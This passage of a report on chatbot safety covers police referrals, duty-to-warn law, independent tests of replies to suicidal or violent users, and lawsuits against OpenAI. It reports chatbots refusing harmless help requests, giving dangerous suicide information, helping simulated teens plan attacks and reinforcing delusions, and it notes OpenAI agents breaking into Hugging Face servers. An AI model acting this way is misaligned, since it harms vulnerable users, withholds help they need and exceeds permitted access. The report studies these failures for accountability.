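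OpenAI therefore requires a fairly strict outside check before it gives the police a conversation they have requested, but relies on its own judgement when deciding whether to refer one to them. Under its published data request policy (OpenAI, 2026), it usually tells users before it hands over their data. The April post doesn't mention any such notice for people OpenAI refers to the police. OpenAI has a good reason not to warn someone who may be about to attack, but it could tell people afterwards, once the police had found no danger.

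### What other companies do

OpenAI's competitors describe their policies in more general terms. Google's rules on government requests allow it to give information to an agency if it reasonably believes that doing so can prevent a death or serious physical harm. Meta says in its rules on violent content, written for social media posts, that it works with the police when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. The privacy policies of Anthropic and Character.AI, like those of most US internet companies, permit disclosure to protect people's safety.

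These rules allow a company to call the police but don't specify when it will. The differences in wording could still matter, because Google's and Meta's tests don't require the harm to be imminent. Either company could have reported a user like Van Rootselaar in June 2025 under its own test, though neither would have been required to.

Anthropic filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its own staff and offices, according to Focal News' *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Five of the reports concerned threats users made in conversations with Claude. Anthropic gave San Francisco police information identifying those users even when its security staff doubted the threats were credible.

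On this evidence, Anthropic used a lower threshold for calling the police to protect its own employees than OpenAI had used to protect the public in Tumbler Ridge. An employer has a duty to protect its staff, and the police can act more easily on a threat against a known office than on a vague one against strangers. Even so, the difference would be hard to justify to a victim's family, so companies should publish one threshold and apply it to everyone.

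### The arguments for and against calling more often

The families and the OpenAI staff who wanted more referrals can point out that the company sees things nobody else does. A teenager may hide a plan from her parents and teachers but describe it to a chatbot. If the company only bans her, it loses the one chance anyone had to notice the plan, and the danger remains. In its complaint, British Columbia argues that "one telephone call" could have prevented the eight deaths, and that call would have taken little effort.

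The police can also combine a referral with what they already know. In the example above, suppose half of the 81 people planning attacks had a record of violence or gun seizures, compared with 2% of the 1,000 wrongly referred. Selecting only people with such records would leave about 60, two-thirds of whom would be planning an attack. OpenAI can't do this because it has only the conversations. In Tumbler Ridge, the RCMP knew about the guns and the illness, OpenAI knew about the violent messages, and neither had the other's information.

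This is the best argument for more referrals, and it answers much of the objection about low base rates. But the check would miss the other half of the attackers, and people in heavily policed neighbourhoods are more likely to have a record whether or not they are dangerous. The argument also depends on the police having time to check and doing so before they visit.

Opponents of more referrals worry about harm to people who are wrongly reported. OpenAI argued after the shooting that an unannounced police visit can distress young people and their families. The danger is greater for someone in a psychotic episode, who may already believe the police are coming. Unwanted thoughts of violence are also a common symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder, and people who have them rarely act on them. Someone describing such thoughts to a chatbot for the first time may be looking for help.

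Police referrals could also drive dangerous people to a service with no reviewers or to a model run on their own computer. Van Rootselaar apparently cut back on ChatGPT when it became stricter, and users who expect a police report have a stronger reason to leave. People who would never hurt anyone might stop confiding in a chatbot, even if they have told nobody else.

Monitoring chats raises a privacy objection even when it doesn't lead to a referral. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A company can't find the rare dangerous user without scanning everyone's chats, so all users lose some privacy.

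These arguments support referring serious cases to the police more often and having the police respond more carefully. A company could send a report marked for a records check, and ask for an urgent visit only if it had evidence of a specific plan. At present, a company may never learn whether its referral was right, so the police would then tell it what they found to help its reviewers learn from their mistakes.

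Some cases need a response short of calling the police. OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which someone fixates on violence, and that the company might pause an account if this happens several times. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence. Such an alert might have applied to Van Rootselaar, who was 17 when OpenAI banned her, but parental controls did not exist until that September. Her mother already knew about her illness and the police visits, so it is uncertain how much an alert would have changed.

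OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. The reports would be most useful if they showed how often police found a real danger after a referral, how often they found none, and how many banned users later committed serious violence. The last number is the hardest to collect, but nobody can estimate how many attackers the reviewers miss without it.

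### What therapists' duty to warn can teach

Therapists have faced a similar choice for decades. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him and let him go, nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and about two months later he killed her.

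Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Many other states adopted some version of the duty, while some allow therapists to give a warning but don't require it.

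Canadian law contains a similar idea. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that public safety can override the confidentiality between lawyer and client. The court considered whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the risk was of death or serious injury, and whether it was imminent. OpenAI's threshold uses much the same language, but the court was deciding when a professional is allowed to break confidentiality, and the families want to establish that a company has a duty to do so.

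In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI denies that it has the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. The company's argument is reasonable. A therapist has professional training, meets the patient, and can ask questions and arrange treatment, whereas no human at OpenAI speaks to most of its hundreds of millions of users. A duty to recognise every dangerous user would be far heavier than any duty the law places on a therapist.

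The comparison with a therapist is stronger once someone at the company has read the conversation. The company then knows about a particular user, and its staff may have more of that user's own words than a therapist would hear in months. About a dozen people at OpenAI knew about Van Rootselaar. The claim that they had to act on what they knew is much narrower than the claim that OpenAI had to find her, and it doesn't depend on treating ChatGPT as a therapist.

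Even so, California's rule for therapists might not have covered the victims. According to Johnson, the places Van Rootselaar allegedly discussed include a mall in Edmonton and a tower in Calgary, but she attacked her family and a school in her own town. A duty to warn identifiable victims works well for threats like the Florida man's, but badly when someone is considering many targets. In those cases, the useful warning is one to the police about the attacker. Even that may not be enough, since Tarasoff was killed after the psychologist had called the police.

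Some evidence suggests that a duty to warn can backfire. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared US states that adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times and estimated that mandatory duties increased homicides by 5%. Patients might stop telling therapists about violent thoughts, or therapists might avoid patients who seem dangerous. Either way, fewer dangerous people would get treatment.

The estimate is uncertain. US homicide rates rose and fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s for reasons unrelated to therapy, and a comparison between states can't fully account for them. A 5% increase in all homicides also seems large for a law that affects only people who see a therapist or might have seen one. But the proposed mechanism is plausible, and it could apply to chatbot users too, since they can switch to another service in minutes.

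The wording of a duty can also affect what people do. *Tarasoff, Myth and Reality* (Givelber, Bowers and Blitch, 1984), a survey of therapists, found that many believed the ruling required them to warn the victim, when it required only reasonable care. A company facing lawsuits might make the same mistake and report every doubtful case to protect itself. In the worked example, if reviewers sent every flagged case to the police, only about one referral in 1,100 would be right.

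Liability could also discourage a company from looking for dangerous conversations. If it is responsible only for what its reviewers know, it can reduce its legal risk by employing fewer reviewers or flagging fewer conversations. A duty to act on what reviewers find therefore needs a minimum standard for detection, such as regular outside checks of how many dangerous conversations the software misses. It also needs to protect a company that follows a reasonable procedure but still makes the wrong decision, because otherwise the safest legal strategy could be to report nearly everyone.

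## What independent tests of chatbots have found

Outside tests are an important check on the scores that OpenAI and Anthropic give their own models. The tests on suicide mostly show that chatbots recognise a crisis more reliably than they act on it. Results vary much more on how often chatbots give dangerous information, partly because the tests access the models in different ways and score replies by different rules.

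### Thirty questions about suicide

*Psychiatric Services* published an early study led by Ryan McBain of RAND on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued OpenAI. Thirteen clinicians had rated 30 questions by how much harm a direct answer could do. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times. They counted a reply as direct if it gave specific information or guidance that answered the question, and counted refusals, deflections and general safety messages as nondirect.

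No chatbot directly answered a very-high-risk question, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. But ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions 78% of the time, and it often avoided harmless ones, such as a request for good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. The researchers ran the test in October 2024, so the results are out of date, but others have reused the questions.

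In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues put the questions to five newer chatbots and collected 30,000 replies for *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026). They tested each chatbot on its public website and through its application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build products on a model. The table shows how often each chatbot directly answered the five high-risk questions.

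| Chatbot | Through the API | On the public website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 61% | 41% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6) | 95% | 61% |
| Gemini (3 Flash) | 65% | 85% |
| Grok (4.1 Fast) | 99% | 18% |
| Meta's Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 38% |

For very-high-risk questions, 24.8% of API replies were direct, compared with 4.6% on the websites. Claude answered one question about lethality every time through the API and never on its website, so something in the website product evidently blocked the answer. That protects people who use Claude's website, but not necessarily a child who talks to the same model inside a video game.

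Website safeguards can also keep people from getting help. When the researchers wrote that they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok always answered directly through the API but never on its website. An indirect reply may still include a helpline, but someone who asks for advice and is refused may not ask again.

Anthropic and xAI, the maker of Grok, publish the system prompts for their public chatbots. OpenAI and Meta do not, which makes it harder for outsiders to work out why each company's chatbot behaves differently on its website and through its API.

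### Partial credit for a reply

Directness is a poor measure of whether a reply would help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how helpful replies from 25 models would be. The researchers work at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models and supplies training data. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, most of them three messages long. For each conversation, they also chose 6 to 20 things a good reply should do and weighted each from 1 to 20. A model's score is the share of the total weight that its final reply earns.

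The median model scored 71.4% and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content and 98.2% of those for avoiding moralising, but only 46.0% of those for calming the crisis (de-escalation).

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step for connecting the user to help. But when the researchers examined 200 of these conversations, they found that the model had offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them. Usually the model had given generic advice where the clinicians wanted a specific service or safety step.

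Muse Spark's lead may partly reflect the length of its replies. Its typical reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and a longer reply has more chances to meet each criterion. When the researchers adjusted for length, Muse Spark fell from first to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, because a safety plan takes space, but a person in crisis may not read 747 words. Meta, whose models took the top three places, also bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, so it would help if other groups tried to repeat the result.

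### How scoring changes the verdict

When chatbots answer high-risk questions about lethality, they often also say they are worried about the user and give a helpline number. Cantor and colleagues found a referral to a helpline or professional in 67.5% of direct answers to high- and very-high-risk questions.

Under the RAND rule, the reply is direct with or without the helpline. A reply of only "I can't help with that" would be nondirect, which looks like the safer result. *DistressBench*, however, can score the first reply higher than the refusal. The criteria and weights below are invented, but the scoring rule is real.

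| Criterion | Weight | Answer with helpline | Bare refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises that the user may be suicidal | 20 | met | not met |
| Gives a crisis line | 18 | met | not met |
| Responds warmly | 12 | met | not met |
| Does not moralise | 10 | met | met |
| Gives no dangerous information | 20 | not met | met |
| Asks whether the user is safe now | 15 | not met | not met |
| Mentions the limits of a chatbot | 5 | not met | not met |
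| **Score** | **100** | **60%** | **30%** |

The reply with dangerous information scores twice as high as the refusal. Neither result is satisfactory, because the RAND rule does not account for the missing help and the weighted average allows warmth to offset a dangerous answer.

Both replies would probably fail VERA-MH, a test developed at the mental health company Spring Health. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) explains that the test rates a conversation on five dimensions, basing each rating on the worst fault. Sharing information about methods counts as "high potential for harm", and so does failing to give crisis resources to someone who needs them. Rating by the worst fault seems the most sensible of the three rules for deciding whether a reply is acceptable, though it is less useful for measuring gradual improvement.

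### Tests with simulated patients

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which one language model plays the user and adapts to the chatbot's replies. This can show how a chatbot handles someone who reveals a problem slowly or turns down help, which a fixed list of questions can't. The model playing the user has 100 profiles to follow, which vary in suicide risk, openness, isolation and other characteristics. Ten of them have no suicide risk, to catch false alarms. After a conversation of up to 30 turns, another model grades it by answering up to 35 short questions, starting with those about the most serious faults.

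Bentley and colleagues had clinicians rate 90 such conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using an earlier version of the test. The clinicians marked a chatbot down for missing signs of risk in only 1.5% of ratings, but in 53.3% they marked it down for never properly checking whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was in danger. Rein and colleagues cite another study that tested ten general-purpose models with VERA-MH, none of which scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding users to human care.

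SAFE-Teen, by Mock and colleagues at Stanford and the testing company Vals AI, covers some of the newest models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, based on concerns raised in earlier evaluations by groups such as Common Sense Media. When a simulated teenager reached a decision, such as whether to accept help, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different choice. Because the copies were identical up to that point, the researchers could see how much the teenager's behaviour affected the chatbot.

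Chatbots failed on emotional dependence 17.6 percentage points more often when the teenager turned down outside help. Instructing the chatbot that it was talking to a teenager and should focus on safety cut this increase to 1.6 points. Without that instruction, failures on mental health diagnosis and on help with substance misuse each rose by about 12 points when the teenager pushed back against a refusal.

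The researchers also read the reasoning some chatbots saved before replying. When a chatbot noted a risk in its reasoning but did not plan every necessary step, its reply failed 58% of the time, not much better than the 66% failure rate when it missed the risk. When it planned every step, its reply failed 14% of the time. Some chatbots decided not to suggest counselling again because the teenager had already said no. Respecting a refusal is usually right, but a chatbot could still ask what makes getting help feel difficult.

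Overall failure rates without the safety instruction ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the instruction, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest rate, 7.5%, which gives some independent support to Meta's good results on *DistressBench*. A chatbot fails a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any of the copies, so these rates don't measure how likely an ordinary conversation is to go wrong. In the comparison between teenagers who accepted help and those who declined it, the failure rates without the instruction were 19.9% and 23.7% respectively, about half the headline figure of 43.3%.

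### Requests for help with violence

In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, published a test of ten popular chatbots. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland who were interested in committing violence. The scenarios reflected real kinds of attack, including school shootings and knife attacks, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

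Eight of the chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, helped the supposed attackers in more than half of their replies, such as by giving advice on places to target (LexisNexis' *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*). Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, but only Claude "reliably discouraged" the attackers, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

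A chatbot can refuse a request without discouraging violence, so OpenAI's count of ChatGPT's refusals to Van Rootselaar doesn't show how often it tried to talk her out of violence. Chatbots also rarely discouraged violence in the real chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, so the weakness isn't limited to tests with invented users.

CCDH campaigns against online harm, and it designed the scenarios with CNN to expose failures. The results therefore show that the chatbots could fail badly, but not how often they fail in normal use. Still, a user who presents as a 13-year-old interested in an attack should be an easy case, and eight of the ten chatbots handled it wrongly more than half the time.

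Claude did well here but not on every risk, so a regulator or parent who relied on a single ranking could easily be misled. In Cantor and colleagues' test, Claude answered suicide questions directly more often than any other chatbot, 78.1% of the time across all risk levels. Some of those answers were useful, but Claude also answered some high-risk questions directly.

### Newer models are not always safer

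CCDH's 2025 report *Fake Friend* examined ChatGPT's replies to vulnerable teenagers. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues later gave prompts from CCDH's test to three successive OpenAI models in *Beyond Simulations* (2026). The table shows the share of harmful replies they reported.

| Topic | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Eating disorders | 18% | 58% | 54% |
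| Substance use | 31% | 54% | 45% |

GPT-5.1 did much worse than GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 but still worse than GPT-5. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a rival mental health chatbot that did far better than all three models. Slingshot has an obvious interest in that result, but its interest doesn't explain why one OpenAI model did so much worse than another.

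*Empathy Is Not What Changed (2026)* compared GPT-4o with two smaller successors on mental health conversations. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on detecting a crisis (8.95 versus 8.03 out of 10) but lower on giving safe advice (9.28 versus 9.79). Empathy hardly changed, although users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o had valued its emotional responsiveness.

An overall score can hide what has changed between versions of a model, as with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. On *DistressBench*, Fable 5.1 scored 71.6% and Fable 5 scored 69.4%. But Fable 5 returned a blank final reply in 7.5% of attempts, each of which scored zero. On the conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5 scored higher, at 74.9% to 72.6%.

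Fable 5 also returned blank responses in the wrong conversations: 34.2% of attempts at those with escalating distress, but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic or the service they used to access the model was responsible, and people using the Claude app may never see the problem. A test that scores every refusal as safe would have counted these blank responses as successes.

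### Realism, grading and timing

Simulated patients may be easier to deal with than real ones. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated patients with depression wrote too much, varied too little and improved too quickly. The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study rated the simulated users' writing only "somewhat realistic". Their ratings of how openly a user disclosed suicidal thoughts matched the researchers' instructions 36.5% of the time. This is a serious weakness because vague disclosures are the hardest to recognise. No teenagers checked the messages in SAFE-Teen.

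The conversations are also short compared with the months that Lines and Soelberg spent talking to ChatGPT. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that grading the end of a conversation misses risk that builds up during it. That is probably true, but nobody in these studies found a reliable way to measure this risk. Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to rate each reply in a conversation separately, but dropped the measure because the clinicians agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

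Language models grade most of these tests because clinicians can't read tens of thousands of conversations. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the main automated grader's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. But the four automated graders in the study caught only 77% to 85% of the faults that clinicians considered highly harmful.

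Overall agreement rates can also overstate how well a grader judges replies. The grader in SAFE-Teen matched most clinicians 91% of the time, but many of those judgements were about whether a criterion applied. On the replies themselves, agreement was 0.66. Agreement is higher on simple questions. Cantor and colleagues' grader agreed with people on 96.3% of replies because it only had to decide whether a reply answered the question. Clinicians can also agree on every checklist item and still disagree about whether they would send the reply, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean good care.

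By the time a study appears, the product has usually changed. The first RAND study came out ten months after its test, when GPT-5 had already replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. Cantor and colleagues published in October 2026, a month after OpenAI released its system card for GPT-6 Astra. A company can fairly object that the results are out of date, but it should then run the same test on the new version and publish the score. McBain similarly called for shared tests that clinicians help design, with public results.

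Companies sometimes dispute how a test was done, as OpenAI did over the parental alerts that never reached Common Sense Media's testers. OpenAI's answer was incomplete, but it was useful because the testers could check it against their own records.

### Evidence from real users

Stamatis and colleagues came closest to studying real people in crisis. They audited 20,000 user conversations with Ash, Slingshot's mental health app, which has several layers of safeguards for suicide and self-harm. Clinicians found no case of suicide risk in which Ash had failed to provide crisis resources, but they found three mentions of self-harm without suicidal intent where it did not intervene. This is encouraging, but Slingshot was checking its own product, and people who choose a mental health app may differ from people who use ChatGPT for homework and later mention that they want to die.

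The audit examined Ash's responses, not what happened to its users. None of these studies measured whether people in crisis contacted a helpline, hurt themselves or recovered, and Rein and colleagues state that they do not claim their scores predict real harm. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial that did measure symptoms, but it tested a chatbot built for therapy, not how a general-purpose chatbot responds to an emergency.

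Helplines could collect some of the missing evidence fairly cheaply. They could ask callers whether a chatbot had referred them and, with consent, contact them again a few weeks later. A chatbot company could also randomly vary how it offers the helpline, for example by showing some users a number and offering to start a text chat for others, then compare how many reach a counsellor. That would be a more direct measure of whether users get help than the wording of a reply, though it wouldn't prove that either version saves lives.

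## Lawsuits by families and state attorneys general

Tests can show how a chatbot replies, but a court has to decide whether the replies harmed a particular person and whether the company should pay. No jury appears to have decided either question yet for any of the deaths linked to ChatGPT, Gemini or Character.AI. So far, courts have mostly issued early rulings on which claims a jury may hear.

### What a family has to prove

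The Raines make most of the usual claims. According to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, they accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT defectively and of not warning users about its dangers, and they base both accusations on strict liability as well as negligence. They are also suing for wrongful death and under California's Unfair Competition Law. The table shows roughly what each claim requires, though the details vary by state.

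| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | Main difficulty with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the harm | The court has to treat the chatbot as a product |
| Failure to warn | The maker knew or could have known of a risk that users would not recognise, and gave no adequate warning | A warning might not have changed what the user did |
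| Negligence | The company owed the person a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm | It is unclear what duty a company owes its users, or strangers they attack |
| Wrongful death | One of the wrongs above caused the death | Relatives can only win if the underlying claim succeeds |
| Deceptive trade practices | The company misled consumers about the product | Private plaintiffs often have to show that they lost money |

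Under strict liability, a maker can be liable for a dangerous product even if it took reasonable care. California gives plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that its design caused the harm, in which case the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Plaintiffs can strengthen their case by pointing to a safer design the maker could have used. The Raines say OpenAI already had one, because it blocked users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

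Causation is usually the hardest part of these cases to prove. In California, the product must have been a substantial factor in the harm, though it need not be the only one. A company can therefore be liable for the death of someone who was already depressed, but not if that person would have died anyway.

Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a person's own independent act, which breaks the chain of causation from anyone else's earlier conduct, with narrow exceptions. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court ruled that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. An AI company could argue that it owes its users even less. The families' best answer is that they accuse ChatGPT of encouraging suicide and giving information about methods, which is much worse than failing to refer someone.

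The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, may find it easier than most plaintiffs to rebut the argument that he was already ill. Tech Justice Law, which represents them, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. But some teenagers hide their distress from everyone, so a jury would still need to see how his beliefs changed over the three months of conversations.

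### The ruling in Garcia v. Character Technologies

On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, let most of Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death go ahead. Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, had asked her to dismiss it. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

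Character Technologies argued that its characters' messages are speech protected by the First Amendment, as films and video games are. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had questioned whether the First Amendment protects a decision that a company leaves to an AI.

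One argument for protecting chatbot output as speech is that people use chatbots to get information and ideas, and without protection a government might be able to ban answers it disliked. An argument against is that no person chose or meant the particular words that Setzer read. Even if later courts call chatbot output speech, families won't automatically lose, since the law already punishes some speech, such as fraud.

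Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product. Courts generally refuse to apply product liability to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled that a publisher was not liable to two people who became seriously ill after relying on its mushroom guide. Conway held that Character.AI was a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas or expression within it.

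A failure to check users' ages is clearly a matter of product design rather than expression. A flattering or delusional reply is harder to classify, because its words are expression but the tendency to flatter comes from training, which is a series of design decisions. The suits over GPT-4o depend heavily on judges treating such replies as the result of design. Google has already argued in the Gavalas case that the family is really complaining about what Gemini said.

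The judge found it plausible that Character Technologies owed its users a duty of care, because it had released an app that created a foreseeable risk. She let the deceptive practices claim and claims against Google proceed but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Judges in California may find the ruling persuasive but don't have to follow it.

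### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. It is the main reason people usually can't sue Facebook over another user's post. A company gets no such protection for content it helped create.

Section 230 seems not to cover ChatGPT's replies, because ChatGPT composes them itself. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it does not cover generative AI. A company could respond that a model only recombines text that other people wrote, but a newspaper is responsible for its articles even though they also rely on other people's words and facts. The company has a better argument when a chatbot merely repeats a web page or the user's own message.

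Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss, so Judge Conway did not rule on it. OpenAI invoked the law in its defense against the Raines' lawsuit. No appeals court appears to have settled whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's replies.

A plaintiff can't avoid Section 230 just by suing over false advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed a claim that Google had advertised its app store as safe while it carried scam apps, though the plaintiffs could try again (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). Third parties made those apps, so for OpenAI to win in the same way, a court would first have to accept that somebody else provided ChatGPT's replies.

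### Raine and the grouped California cases

In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct. They allege that the company once told its models to refuse to discuss suicide, told them in May 2024 to stay in the conversation instead, and later removed suicide from its list of prohibited topics.

OpenAI answered in November that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also blamed his misuse of the product, citing terms that forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and require users under 18 to have a parent's permission.

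The argument about earlier suicidal thoughts is serious because it bears directly on causation. The argument about misuse is much weaker. Misuse generally excuses a maker only if the maker could not have foreseen it, and OpenAI itself estimates that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. A rule in the terms of use also does little to protect a teenager in crisis.

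In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The suits came from courts in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego (Tech Justice Law, *Case Update*). One judge now handles the steps before trial, such as disputes over documents, but each plaintiff keeps a separate claim.

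Five of the eight cases discussed in the request for coordination concern deaths, and the people who died were aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

Matthew Raine and the bank representing Suzanne Adams's estate opposed coordinating the lawsuits. Coordination avoids repeated work and contradictory rulings, but it can delay a family whose case was further along. Murphy's order paused every case until the court system assigned a judge. Lawyers expect the Habib, Hill and Works suits to join the group. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), it was still unclear on 1 December whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

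### Florida and the Florida State University shooting

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, after an inquiry linked to an April 2025 shooting in which a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The state alleges that they marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks, according to PBS NewsHour's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* (2026). The Miami Herald reported that Uthmeier told reporters he named Altman personally because Altman had been "very central" to pushing the most harmful features, and that damages could reach billions of dollars.

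In September Uthmeier asked a Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. The limit on new models seems far too broad for a case about what OpenAI told Floridians, since it would affect ChatGPT users everywhere. A judge could address much of the alleged harm to children with a narrower order on age checks.

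The widow of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting has separately sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Its claim that it could not have known is stronger here than in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where its staff had reviewed the attacker's account, but it doesn't fully answer the allegation that ChatGPT itself helped the gunman. The widow also argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

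### What the other states want

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states share lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it knew otherwise. They say the chatbot encouraged suicide, reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. They also object to the age rating OpenAI gave its app and say the company collected children's data without proper consent. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents what they had told the chatbot.

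All eight rely on consumer protection laws. Arkansas uses its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and its Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act, and Montana also brings a privacy claim. The states also allege a public nuisance, an unreasonable harm to the community as a whole. That claim may be harder to win. A California appeals court recently refused to revive nuisance and negligence claims by four school districts against social media companies, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. However, a state usually has broader authority to sue over a nuisance than a school district does.

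Arkansas is suing OpenAI for $10,000 per violation, another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, and refunds for users. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state also wants to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work. The states cite a July incident in which OpenAI's agents, programs that act with little supervision, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can keep those models in line with human values. These limits on testing and development have little to do with how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal teenager, and they could distract a court from simpler remedies.

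Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and the SCOPE Act, a children's online safety law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). The state is seeking independent safety reviews and a ban on ChatGPT for minors (WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban* (2026)).

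Politics may have influenced some of these suits. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was running for the US Senate with support from Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, according to Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026). Of the eight states that sued together, only Arizona has a Democratic attorney general. But concern about chatbots is bipartisan. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that 42 states, led by New York, are investigating OpenAI.

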